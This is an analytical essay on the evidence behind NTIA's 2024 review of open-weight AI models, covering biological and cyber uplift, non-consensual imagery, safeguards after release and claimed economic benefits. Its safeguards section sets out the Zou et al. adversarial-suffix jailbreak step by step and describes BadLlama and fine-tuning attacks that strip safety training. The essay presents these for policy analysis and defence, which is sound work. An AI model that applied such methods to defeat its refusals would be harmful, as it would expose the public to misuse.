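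There are good reasons to keep some details of such tests secret, and OpenAI withheld most of its tasks and its marking scheme for fear of spreading dangerous information. But it published its design, sample size and average scores, so outsiders can work out how little the study could detect. They can't do that with Meta's one-sentence description, which shows that Meta looked for the problem but gives NTIA no way to judge how thoroughly.

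### CyberSecEval and hacking

Meta was much more open about hacking. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) gives the method and results of a benchmark that Meta described to NTIA as the most extensive of its kind. The benchmark measures how often models write insecure code for honest programmers and how often they agree to help attackers.

For the part about attackers, security professionals wrote sentence fragments, which the researchers combined into requests. A Llama model then reworded the requests to make them more varied. This produced 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories of attack. The categories listed in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) include reconnaissance, evading detection and moving through a network. A second language model judged whether each reply would help an attacker.

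Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. On average, the models complied with 53% of the requests, and those that specialised in code complied more often. The judge made some mistakes. Of the replies it marked as helpful to an attacker, 94% really were, and it caught 84% of all such replies. If those rates hold across the whole benchmark, the true level of compliance was slightly higher:

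0.53 × 0.94 / 0.84 ≈ 0.59

The CyberSecEval results do not show that the models made hacking easier. One of the sample prompts asks for a script to scan a network for vulnerable services, which is routine work for people who defend networks, and free tools already do it. CyberSecEval did not compare attackers who had a model with attackers who had only those tools. The scores also depend on how another model rated the reply, not on whether the code worked, so a model could comply with every request and still be useless to a competent hacker.

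In its comment, Meta said it had used CyberSecEval to reduce the risks of its Code Llama-Instruct model before release, and so provided one of the safest coding assistants available. The comment left out the test results, which Meta had published elsewhere. Code Llama's 34-billion-parameter Instruct version, which Bhatt and colleagues called the most capable coding model they had tested, passed only 75% of the tests for secure code. Better coding models were generally more likely to suggest insecure code, perhaps because they had learned insecure practices more thoroughly from their training data.

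NTIA reasonably concluded that the marginal cyber risk was unclear and probably depended on the kind of attack and the skill of the attacker. In the main text of its report, it wrote that Llama 2 may have helped criminals obtain employees' login details, but in a footnote citing the security company CrowdStrike, it stated this as fact. NTIA also cited early experiments in which closed models hacked websites without human help, so the danger was not specific to open weights. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected any near-term help with finding and exploiting software flaws to go mainly to attackers who were already capable.

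### Sexual images and the 860-million-parameter problem

Hugging Face ranked sexual imagery above weapons and hacking, calling non-consensual intimate imagery, in this context mostly fake sexual pictures and videos of real people, "the most serious and pressing risk factor" of new models. It considered how new the misuse was, how easily it could spread, how much difference openness made, and how severe the harm was. Biological weapons could do far more damage, but in early 2024 there was little evidence that language models made them easier to develop, while people were already using image generators to abuse others.

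The ranking was sensible, but Hugging Face did little to document it. It did not estimate how many images or victims there were, or what share of the images came from open models. It also said that the most concerning models fell well below the proposed size thresholds and that groups with moderate resources could easily train them from scratch. It cited no source for the claim about training, which, even if correct, applies to organised groups and not to a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate and needs a model someone else has built.

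Hugging Face hosted image models, so it had little to gain from saying that openness made this problem worse. But its proposal to regulate harmful uses of both open and closed models would have burdened it less than limits on downloads.

NTIA assembled better evidence, including comments from the child-protection organisation Thorn and reports by Stanford researchers and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. It found that open models posed a greater risk than closed models or older technology. Making realistic fakes no longer took time and skill with photo-editing software. Synthetic images of child abuse had mostly been unrealistic, such as anime-style drawings, but could now pass for photographs. Anyone with a few pictures of a victim could produce any number of fake images at little or no cost. NTIA warned that the volume could overwhelm online platforms and the police.

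NTIA noted that someone had used a closed model to make the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024. Unlike the developer of an open model, however, the provider of a closed model can block certain prompts and tighten its filters after an incident.

NTIA's main example of an open model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator with 860 million parameters. Researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in its training data. NTIA wrote that the model could generate such material directly and that developers had built apps on fine-tuned versions of it.

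NTIA's clearest evidence of added harm came from image generators, which were outside the category that the President had asked about. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model started at tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA used 10 billion as a rough lower limit. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had fewer than 1 billion, the largest version of Stable Diffusion had about 3 billion, and no open-weight image generator of the time had more than 10 billion. The order's examples of danger also didn't include sexual abuse.

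NTIA acknowledged the problem and said it had extrapolated its findings on social harms from smaller models. It expected the threat to grow as open models improved. That is plausible, but restricting larger models would not necessarily help. A ban on publishing the weights of dual-use foundation models would not have affected Stable Diffusion 1.5 or any app built on it.

A size threshold is a crude tool because a small specialised model can be more dangerous in its specialty than a large general-purpose model. NTIA recognised this in biology, arguing that sufficiently capable biological design tools, which help scientists design DNA or organisms, belonged in the discussion whatever their size. Evo, the DNA model that someone had retrained on virus data, had only 7 billion parameters.

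### The evidence by late 2026

NTIA's statement that no model improves on the internet for weapons work is no longer reliable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, reports a 2026 study in which novices did eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. How often they were right is unclear from this ratio, which would fit a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%. The effect is still far larger than the one OpenAI measured with GPT-4.

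The review also describes a randomised trial with 153 participants, apparently the one reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Novices attempted laboratory tasks that resembled parts of the process for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks, although those with access made modestly more progress on intermediate steps.

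One likely reason is that much laboratory skill comes from practice and is hard to put into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses "real uplift" to mean an improvement in what people can do, rather than in what they know. In its pilot study, people with no experience of biology laboratories attempted a complex procedure with either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The results of the larger trial support OpenAI's suspicion in 2024 that laboratory skill is a bigger obstacle than information. But people with some training may benefit more. The review describes junior researchers who carried out successful gene-editing experiments with CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents that helps plan such experiments.

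Current models are considerably stronger than those of mid-2025, so the laboratory result may already be out of date. These studies also compare people who have a language model with people who do not, so they provide little evidence about the difference between open and closed weights. But their results make that difference more important. When models added little to a search engine, removing their refusals could not add much either. If a model makes novices several times as accurate, its developer has more reason to protect it, and users gain more by removing the refusals from an open version.

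When NTIA used the word "unclear" about hacking, it was describing the models of early 2024. Models have since become far better at attacking computer systems, and testing whether a model will write a script is a poor way to assess one that can carry out an attack by itself. By August 2024, Meta's CyberSecEval benchmarks already included tests of autonomous attacks. Strong results from closed models are the kind of early warning NTIA wanted, but measuring the risk of a particular open release would still require testing that model after fine-tuning.

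The finding on sexual imagery needs the least revision because it rested on past misuse rather than a forecast. Better image generators do not make the old ones less harmful, and people who downloaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 can keep using and copying it. The size threshold that excluded that model lapsed with the executive order in January 2025.

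## Can a developer limit misuse after the weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use, withdraw access or make anyone keep the safeguards. Meta, which had good reason to play this down, told NTIA that it knew of no way to regain control that "determined, well-resourced, and capable actors" could not overcome. Developers can still do a lot to limit misuse before release by choosing what the model learns and who receives it. After release, they depend mostly on others, such as operators of websites that host copies.

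### What release gives up

The provider of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious patterns across many requests from one account. Of these safeguards, only the refusals are part of the weights, and users can remove them cheaply. NTIA cited BadLlama, a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 while preserving its performance. At that price, removal is not limited to well-resourced actors, so Meta's concession was too narrow.

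Whoever runs a model can leave out a filter that sits outside it. Meta gives away one such filter, Llama Guard, which checks requests and answers for problematic content. It is useful to a company that wants to keep such content out of its chatbot. NTIA gave the example of an online therapy chatbot, whose makers could add filters for harmful mental health content that a general-purpose developer might not think of. Open weights may well make this kind of product safer, but they don't stop a user who wants the harmful output.

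Developers also can't force people to adopt repairs to an open model. Meta said it had tracked dozens of bugs and suggestions from people who used Llama 2, and had used them to improve its next models. But a fraudster who prefers the old version can keep it, whereas OpenAI can replace a faulty model for all its customers at once. Hugging Face countered that a company may hesitate to withdraw a closed model that it has built into a popular product, and that its internal scrutiny may fail. It cited a Microsoft engineer who had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about the company's image generator. This is a fair criticism of closed providers, but they can still fix or withdraw a model after a delay.

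### The hackers OpenAI cut off

OpenAI's comment to NTIA used the case of state-linked hackers as its main example of what a provider can do with an API. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), which OpenAI published six weeks before the comment, identifies five groups and describes what they did with OpenAI's models.

| Group | Linked to | What it used the models for |
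|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Researching companies and security tools, debugging code, writing text probably meant for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers, looking up intelligence agencies, coding, researching ways to hide processes on a computer |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Coding for apps and websites, writing text probably meant for phishing, researching how malware avoids detection |
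| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding defence experts in the Asia-Pacific region, understanding published software flaws, drafting possible phishing text |
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Researching satellite communications and radar imaging, writing scripts |

OpenAI closed the accounts. It later told NTIA that it could not have stopped the groups if the weights had been public.

That is correct for any group that would have gone to the trouble of running a model itself, but it does not show that closing the accounts prevented much harm. Losing the accounts probably hindered the hackers little. They could have opened new ones, moved to another provider or downloaded Llama 2, and much of the work in the table was translation, background reading and simple programming. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for hacking beyond those of publicly available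 non-AI tools. Microsoft's companion post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), describes the groups as using AI as another productivity tool, and notes that neither company had yet seen particularly novel techniques.

Watching the attackers may have been more useful to OpenAI than disrupting them. OpenAI wrote that watching the most sophisticated attackers reveals practices that may later become widespread, and it can use this information to improve its safeguards. A developer gets no such information from people who run downloaded weights. But hackers are hard to recognise even when they use an API, because requests to debug code or translate a paper look innocent. OpenAI credited collaboration and information sharing with Microsoft for the disruption, so its own logs may not have been enough.

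NTIA instead took the hackers' use of closed models to suggest that adversaries might use them even when open models are available. This limited point is true. Llama 2 had been public for about seven months when OpenAI announced the disruption, yet at least five groups had accepted the risk of working on an American company's servers.

The case is almost no evidence of what hackers generally prefer, though. OpenAI can only catch groups that use its own models, so its announcement would have looked the same if another fifty groups had been running Llama 2 on their own computers. Microsoft's wording, as quoted by TechTarget, was suitably careful. It said the research had found no significant attacks using "the LLMs we monitor closely".

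Quality probably also influenced the hackers' choice. GPT-4 was better than any open model of the time, so a group that wanted the best tool had to use an API. If OpenAI had published GPT-4's weights, hackers would not have had that reason to use the API. NTIA's reply is therefore evidence against the claim that hackers will always choose open models, which OpenAI had not made. It provides little evidence about what they would do with an open model as good as the best closed one.

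Later cases show that one company may see only part of how its users misuse AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes users, apparently in China, who seem to have used or tried to use models from both OpenAI and another American laboratory, in connection with a surveillance operation and to write anti-American articles in Spanish. OpenAI could close their accounts and publish what it knew, but it could not control what they did with the other laboratory's models.

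### Leaks, theft and jailbreaks

Meta argued that closed models create an "illusion of security" because a thief or a careless employee can make secret weights public. Only the developer would then know enough about the model to limit the damage, since no outsider would have had a chance to study it. By contrast, thousands of people have already looked for flaws in an open model.

Meta's examples were weaker than the argument. One was the arrest of a Google engineer in March 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets, but the indictment concerned the chips and software in Google's data centres, not model weights. Meta also cited a survey on the theft of machine-learning models through their interfaces. Hugging Face pointed to newer research on such theft, in which attackers recovered the last layer of a commercial language model by sending it queries. That layer is useful to a competitor or a researcher,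 but nobody can run the model with it alone.

The best-known leak was Meta's. In early 2023 it offered the weights of the first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and in March someone posted them publicly online. Meta presented this release to NTIA as an example of its careful, progressive approach and did not mention the leak. The episode shows that weights can leak, but it is poor evidence about weights that never leave a company's servers, because Meta had already given these to many outsiders.

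Meta had better evidence that people can get around the safeguards on an API. It cited *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) by Zou and colleagues, and so did Hugging Face. The paper describes an automatic way of finding a string of characters, mostly gibberish, that makes a model answer a harmful request when the user adds it to the end. The procedure runs as follows:

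1. Choose a harmful request and an opening for the answer, such as "Sure, here is", on the theory that a model that starts by agreeing will usually carry on.
2. Add an arbitrary string to the request.
3. Use the model's weights to calculate which changes to the string would make that opening more likely.
4. Try a large number of those changes, keep the best one and repeat.
5. Do this for many requests and several models at once, so that the string works generally.

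Step 3 requires the weights, so Zou and colleagues used open models, mainly Vicuna, which is derived from Llama. They then tried the finished strings on closed models. Without a string, GPT-3.5 complied with about 2% of the harmful requests and GPT-4 with 8%. When the researchers tried several strings on each request and counted it as a success if any worked, the rates rose to 87% and 47%. Anthropic's Claude 2 complied with only 2%.

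The result supports the case for open weights because it shows that closed models were much less protected than they seemed. If almost nine in ten harmful requests get through to GPT-3.5, publishing its weights adds less danger than one might think. Researchers also found the weakness openly and told the companies about it before publishing, which is how openness is supposed to improve security. Hugging Face used the paper to support openness, arguing that attacks common to open and closed models reveal the limits of current safety techniques.

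But the researchers found the strings by working on open weights, so an opponent of open release can argue that publishing one model made other companies' models less safe. NTIA partly agreed, writing that experiments on open models can expose new ways to exploit closed models, because open models are easier to manipulate and can share properties with closed ones. It cited a similar case, a jailbreak found on Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

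The gap between the attack's success rates, 87% against GPT-3.5 and 2% against Claude 2, seems more important than either argument. Hugging Face told NTIA that open weights can be riskier than an API if the API's safeguards withstand basic evasion, and it cited Zou and colleagues for an example of such evasion. By that standard, publishing Claude 2's weights would have removed considerably more protection than publishing GPT-3.5's. The difference in risk also changes over time, because a provider can block an attack once it learns of it, but nobody can make the owner of a downloaded model install a fix.

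Fine-tuning could also remove the safeguards of closed models in 2024, but their owners could keep repairing them. NTIA cited researchers who had removed GPT-4's protections through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It noted that a provider can screen the data that customers submit and mix in examples of safe behaviour, but that these defences do not work reliably once people have the weights.

### Releasing a model in steps

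A developer can't recall a model once its weights are public, but it can release the model in stages. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people might use it to write phishing emails, so it published four versions between February and November, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion, and looked for signs of abuse after each one. OpenAI told NTIA that it released the full model after observing no significant misuse.

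This evidence was limited. People ran the smaller versions on their own computers, so OpenAI could notice only misuse that became public. Withholding the large model would also not have stopped any misuse of the small ones. The method works best when harm is visible and appears quickly, and when each version is only slightly more capable than the last.

OpenAI chose differently for GPT-3 in 2020 and offered the model through its first API. It said at the time that selling access would pay for its research, and that it could respond to misuse more easily if it could still change or withdraw that access. The commercial reason was strong, but the safety reason does not depend on it. A company can widen API access and later narrow it, but it cannot undo any stage of a weight release.

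Meta held back some models altogether, including Audiobox and a system that reconstructs images from brain activity. It published only a demonstration and a research paper for Audiobox, and kept the model itself within a research programme that included work on safety. Meta recommended giving some highly advanced models to researchers first, so that they have time to find the risks.

To limit misuse, developers can release weights through a gated repository on Hugging Face, which lets only approved users download them. The developer can ask applicants who they are and require them to sign an agreement not to pass the weights on. Hugging Face argued that reaching many kinds of people, especially independent researchers, matters more than reaching a large number. Gated access can achieve this, but a single dishonest or careless recipient among thousands can make the weights public, as the leak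 of the first Llama showed.

Hugging Face described a stricter arrangement, in which approved researchers can examine every part of a model on an isolated virtual machine but cannot take a copy. This preserves most of the research value and nearly all of the developer's control. However, it needs a lot of computing power and staff, and a hospital could not use it to run the model on its own premises. Hugging Face also mentioned encrypting the weights, but said that nobody had yet deployed this widely.

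### Licences and hosting sites

Llama 2's licence forbids users to break the law, plan violence or intentionally deceive people, and Meta runs channels through which anyone can report violations. NTIA noted that such terms can be hard to enforce, and Meta can act only on violations it learns about. The licence gives legitimate businesses a reason to comply and gives Meta grounds to sue those that don't, but it will not deter state-backed hackers such as Forest Blizzard.

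Hosting sites have more practical power. Hugging Face compared models built for harm, such as those for harassment or fake sexual images, to malware, and said that it moderates them under its content policy. It can attach a warning to a model, steer users towards a safer one, restrict who can download it or remove it. Its example was GPT-4chan, which a programmer made in 2022 by fine-tuning an open model on posts from a message board known for abuse. The model tended to produce harassing text, and Hugging Face disabled access to it. The company also acted against models that imitated a person's voice or likeness without consent.

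Taking down a model does not delete the copies people already have, but it can still limit misuse because most harmful models are obscure and most potential abusers are not very determined. In a comment that NTIA quoted, GitHub similarly said that most things on the internet go unnoticed and that a file becomes widely available only when platforms help people find it. Hugging Face was right to say that removal can drastically reduce availability. It will not stop an intelligence agency, but it might stop a teenager who would otherwise have found an app-ready image generator in a search.

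Removing a model from a hosting platform works less well when the model is popular and comes from a major developer, because thousands of people have copies and can share them through BitTorrent. Hugging Face also judged a model mainly by its purpose and training, so it had little reason to remove a general-purpose model just because some people misused it.

Cloud companies could act too. NTIA observed that large models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal measures such as takedown requests more effective. The arithmetic is simple. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the largest Llama 2 needs

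70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

of memory for its weights alone, and the best graphics cards for home computers in 2024 had 24. Users can compress each parameter to half a byte, with some loss of quality, but that still leaves 35 gigabytes. Many users would have to rent a machine, and the company that rents it out could close their account. Even so, Hugging Face warned that improper uses of rented computers are hard to detect.

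For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the image generator behind the clearest evidence of harm that NTIA found, the same calculation gives less than 2 gigabytes. The model runs easily on a home computer, so cloud companies have no control over it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model trained to refuse a request still has the ability to fulfill it, so a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the ability. Hugging Face cited StarCoder 2, a family of open models for writing code, whose developers removed known malware from the training data to make the models harder to fine-tune for misuse. Hugging Face did not say how much harder it became.

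Restoring the ability requires collecting the missing material and training the model on it, which takes more work than removing refusals. Hugging Face suggested limiting access to harmful datasets to make this harder. Restoring the ability is still possible, as the person who fine-tuned the DNA model Evo on virus data had shown. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that, once the weights are public, a developer's decision not to give a model a dangerous ability is "far from final".

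Filtering also works better for some subjects than for others. A developer can probably leave out the genomes of dangerous viruses and still have a model that is good at almost everything else. But hacking draws on ordinary knowledge of programming, networks and operating systems, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for its customers.

Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

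By those figures, filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It also left most of the new ability intact:

(81 − 33) / (90.5 − 33) ≈ 0.83

On this test, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor. The measure is worthwhile if it does little to hinder legitimate users, but an attacker who downloads the new model instead of the old one still gets a model that is much better at hacking. The scores also do not show how much of the lost ability someone could restore by fine-tuning.

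Researchers have tried to make the weights themselves resist harmful training. Hugging Face cited work on "self-destructing models", which aims to make adapting a model to a harmful task more expensive. NTIA mentioned methods that weaken a model's dangerous knowledge before release. It concluded, however, that there was little technical understanding of the relative effectiveness of various safeguards, and that those of closed models might be significantly stronger.

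### Testing the model an attacker could make

If users can change a model after release, testing only the original version is not enough. OpenAI made this point to NTIA in 2024, but in its own study of biological threats, it changed GPT-4 only by removing its refusals.

It applied the idea much more thoroughly in August 2025, before it published the weights of its two gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, called malicious fine-tuning. The researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in two fields. For biology, they trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find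 hidden text.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

This was a much better test than any the developers had described to NTIA, because it measured what the model could do for a skilled attacker instead of how often it refused. The comparison with o3 also measures the result against a fixed level of danger, not only against what other companies had already published. That answers part of the objection that OpenAI was relying on a rising baseline.

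But the test gives an upper limit only if OpenAI's researchers were at least as good at this as any future attacker. They probably were in August 2025, but people can keep applying newly invented training methods and software to the same weights for years. The comparison with o3 also covers only ability. OpenAI could monitor o3 users and cut them off, so an equally capable open model would still have been riskier. The researchers looked at two kinds of catastrophe, which leaves out fraud, harassment and other common abuses.

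### Making society harder to hurt

OpenAI also considered what to do if an open model did badly in such a test. Since its developer could not rely on safeguards, the only way to make the release safer might be to make the outside world more resilient to misuse. OpenAI thought this necessary in any case, because better algorithms and cheaper computing would eventually make the abilities of the best models widely available, including to hostile countries.

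OpenAI proposed different measures for different threats. Operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure could get early access to a model that is good at hacking, so that they can find and fix their own weaknesses first. Against biological attacks, the best measures might be outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks sooner. A developer that discovers a severe risk could warn the people affected and offer the model only through a limited API while they prepare. OpenAI compared this to security researchers' practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the maker has had time to fix it.

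NTIA agreed that in many cases the most effective protection is downstream of the weights. It suggested better phishing filters, content moderation, support for victims and controls on dangerous materials. An appendix described a hypothetical language model that enables someone with a specialised master's degree to make a weapon from supplies that anyone can legally buy. NTIA wrote that the government should then consider restricting either the models or the supplies.

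The main advantage of this approach is that it protects people whichever model an attacker uses, whether or not its weights are public. It would have been just as useful against the five hacking groups after they lost their accounts. It also suits developers, because other people do and pay for most of the work, though OpenAI had funded some early cyber defence projects.

The comparison with software flaws is less reassuring, however, because some defences take much longer to build than a patch. A software company can often write a patch in days, though its customers may take months to install it, while governments need years to build a system that detects new diseases. Delaying a release helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare defences, and neither OpenAI nor NTIA proposed a way to establish that the defences were ready. There may be no adequate defence against fake sexual images.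 Platforms can stop some of them from spreading, but a person whose photographs are already online can do very little to keep a stranger from using those photographs in an image generator at home.

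## What benefits did developers claim, and does the evidence show them?

Meta and Hugging Face told NTIA that open weights would create economic value, increase competition, let outsiders check AI for faults, keep sensitive data private and improve public services. Their evidence was strongest on research and privacy, where people need the weights to do things an API does not allow. It was weakest on economic value, where both companies cited enormous sums that did not measure the effect of open weights. NTIA accepted that open models had a wide range of benefits, but under its marginal test, a benefit does not count if closed models provide it equally well.

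### The $8.8 trillion estimate

Hugging Face's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration Request for Comments* bases its economic argument on open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and reuse. It puts the software's value to users at $8.8 trillion and its supply-side value at more than $4 billion. From these figures, Hugging Face infers that investment in open technology pays off more than 1,000 times over elsewhere in the economy.

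Both figures come from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou of Harvard Business School. They valued software by what it would cost to write again, as Whitacre (2024) explains in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, a critique of the paper. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the cost of the labour needed to rewrite each widely used package, using a standard formula for software projects. The total is $4.15 billion.
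2. Estimate how many companies use each package. According to the Open Logistics Foundation, the researchers combined a census of the open-source libraries inside applications with BuiltWith, a dataset on the software behind websites.
3. Multiply each package's cost by its number of users and add up the results. The total is $8.8 trillion.

If c is the cost of rewriting a package and n is the number of companies that use it, the ratio between the two totals is:

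Σ(c × n) / Σc ≈ $8.8 trillion / $4.15 billion ≈ 2,100

Hugging Face was wrong to treat the ratio as a return on investment. It is the average number of companies using a package, with expensive packages counting for more. A package used by 2,000 companies has a ratio of 2,000 whether those companies depend on it or barely need it, so the ratio measures how widely companies share software.

The $8.8 trillion also assumes that, without open-source software, every company would write its own copy of all the software it uses. Whitacre objected that companies would usually buy a product instead. In an appendix, the Harvard researchers considered a case where a single firm rewrites each package and sells it to the others. By Whitacre's reading, this gives a value of $177 million, about 50,000 times less. That can hardly be the full value, since it is less than a twentieth of the cost of writing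 the software once, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on what companies would otherwise do. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* quotes a February 2026 report that agrees with Whitacre and compares open-source software with the next-best alternative, such as buying a product. The foundation had sponsored the Harvard paper.

The assumption is even less realistic for model weights. NTIA put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $100 million. If a developer gave away a model that cost as much to train, and 2,000 companies used it, the Harvard method would value it at:

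2,000 × $100 million = $200 billion

But if the free model disappeared, most of those companies would pay for an API, and hardly any would train their own model. The free model therefore saves them the API bill, minus the cost of running the model themselves. That cost can be substantial, because a large language model needs expensive chips to produce every answer, whereas most software runs cheaply on an ordinary computer. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which examines the economics of finding software flaws with AI, notes that open weights replace the API bill with spending on computing, engineering, maintenance and evaluation.

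Hugging Face presented the software figures as context for what to expect from open weights. This was reasonable because there was little direct evidence at the time, and others drew the same inference. NTIA cited the Harvard paper when it wrote that open-source sharing had added trillions to the global economy. Two years later, *Beyond the Binary* still found few studies of the economic impact of open-weight models, and inferred a likely benefit from research on open-source software and open science.

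### A forecast for all of generative AI

Under a heading about the macroeconomic benefits of open models, Meta cited two forecasts. Goldman Sachs had raised its forecast of American economic growth to 2% in 2027 and 2.3% by 2034 because of AI. McKinsey had estimated that generative AI could add between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion to the global economy. Both forecasts concern AI in general, including the closed models that OpenAI and Google sell, so neither shows a benefit of publishing weights.

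To get from McKinsey's total to the part that depends on openness, one would need at least two more numbers:

benefit of openness = total value × share that comes from open models × share of that value that users would lose if they had only closed models

If open models produce 20% of the value, roughly their share of use on one platform in 2025, and a quarter of that would disappear without them, the benefit of openness is 5% of the total, or $130 billion to $220 billion. The benefit is zero if users could switch to closed models and lose nothing. The quarter is hypothetical, and Meta estimated neither share. The formula also leaves out people who never use an open model but may pay less for closed ones because of competition from free weights.

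### What users have saved

NTIA did not put a dollar value on the benefits of open weights. In its overview, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, it called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult".

Frank Nagle, one of the economists behind the $8.8 trillion estimate, has since tried to measure the benefits of open models more directly. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to models from many companies and handles just under 1% of the market. Closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the revenue. Open models were about 84% cheaper and about 10% behind on major benchmarks, and they usually caught up with a given closed model within three to six months.

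Nagle and Yue then ran two simulations and scaled the results up to the whole market for 2025. In the first, they moved customers from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. This saved $24.8 billion, about 70% of what customers were spending, but that is a potential saving and assumes the closed models gave customers nothing that benchmarks miss, such as reliability. In the second, they moved customers who were already using open models to closed ones, which cost those customers between $350 million and $1.23 billion. This second result is the better measure of what open models were already worth to their users.

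Even the realised saving is uncertain, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily and may not be typical. The estimate also leaves out everyone who ran a model on their own computers, and any value from fine-tuning or research that open models made possible. Nagle and Yue think these omitted benefits may be larger than the ones they measured. Still, the measured saving was at most about $1 billion in a year, far below the trillions in the developers' comments.

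The savings have probably grown a lot since then. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 but only 23% in July. Traffic to all other models rose from 2.9 trillion tokens a week to 44.8 trillion in those six months. Some of those models were also closed, so the figures overstate the growth of open weights. Use of the four companies' closed models nearly tripled, so open models seem to have met new demand more than they took existing customers.

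However, token counts are a poor measure of value. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter's data, finds that customers tend to use expensive closed models for valuable tasks and cheap open ones for large volumes of less valuable work. Models priced 10% lower are used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. This comparison between models doesn't show what would happen if one company cut its price, but it suggests that price alone seldom determines which model customers choose. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a similar division on a test of scientific reasoning, where open models gave the best results for the money at low and middle prices and closed models got the highest scores.

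Who paid for research on this subject also matters. For example, Meta commissioned the project behind the Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025). That does not make its findings wrong, but they are much the same as what Meta told NTIA a year earlier.

### Competition and computing power

Meta argued that open models ensure a minimum level of competition. If anyone can download a good model, no company can charge excessive prices for basic abilities, and a start-up can build a product without first training a model. Hugging Face added that data would probably become the next source of monopoly as training got cheaper. A company that runs an open model can keep the value of its own data instead of handing it to a provider.

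Some of the supporting evidence was thin. Meta quoted an article that said open-source developers had made thousands of models derived from "models like Llama", some of them as good as closed models on certain measures. One of the article's examples was BioBERT, a small biomedical model that researchers built on Google's BERT in 2019, four years before Llama existed. Hugging Face claimed that companies increasingly preferred cheap, customisable models, and cited an article from Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that was also urging NTIA to support open models.

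NTIA mostly accepted the argument for products built on models, such as chatbots and legal software. Start-ups could avoid the cost of training, and a company that held the weights could move between cloud providers without rebuilding its product. It could also keep operating if a large developer cut off a potential rival's API access.

NTIA was much more doubtful that open weights would increase competition among the companies that train advanced models. As NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research* explains, such models are expensive to create and cheap to copy, and markets for goods like that tend to end up with a few dominant firms. Publishing one model does not give anyone else the means to train the next. NTIA illustrated this with Meta's plan to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024. At a modest price of $20,000 each, they would cost:

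350,000 × $20,000 = $7 billion

The request for a shared national computing resource for American researchers was for $2.6 billion over six years. Leading universities had only hundreds of these chips.

NTIA warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it was. Many companies might appear to be competing while a few still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. A large company might also publish a model to make its technology the standard, benefit from outsiders' unpaid improvements and sell licences later. Meta had cited PyTorch, its free software library for building AI models, as a success for openness, with more than 2,400 contributors and 150,000 projects. NTIA quoted the policy analyst Alex Engler, who thought that PyTorch and Google's rival library, TensorFlow, might have further entrenched both companies. Both views could be right, since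 a free tool can help thousands of developers and also strengthen its owner.

In its executive summary, NTIA stated without qualification that open models decentralise control of the AI market, but in the competition chapter it called the effects uncertain and judged open weights unlikely to change the advanced model industry substantially.

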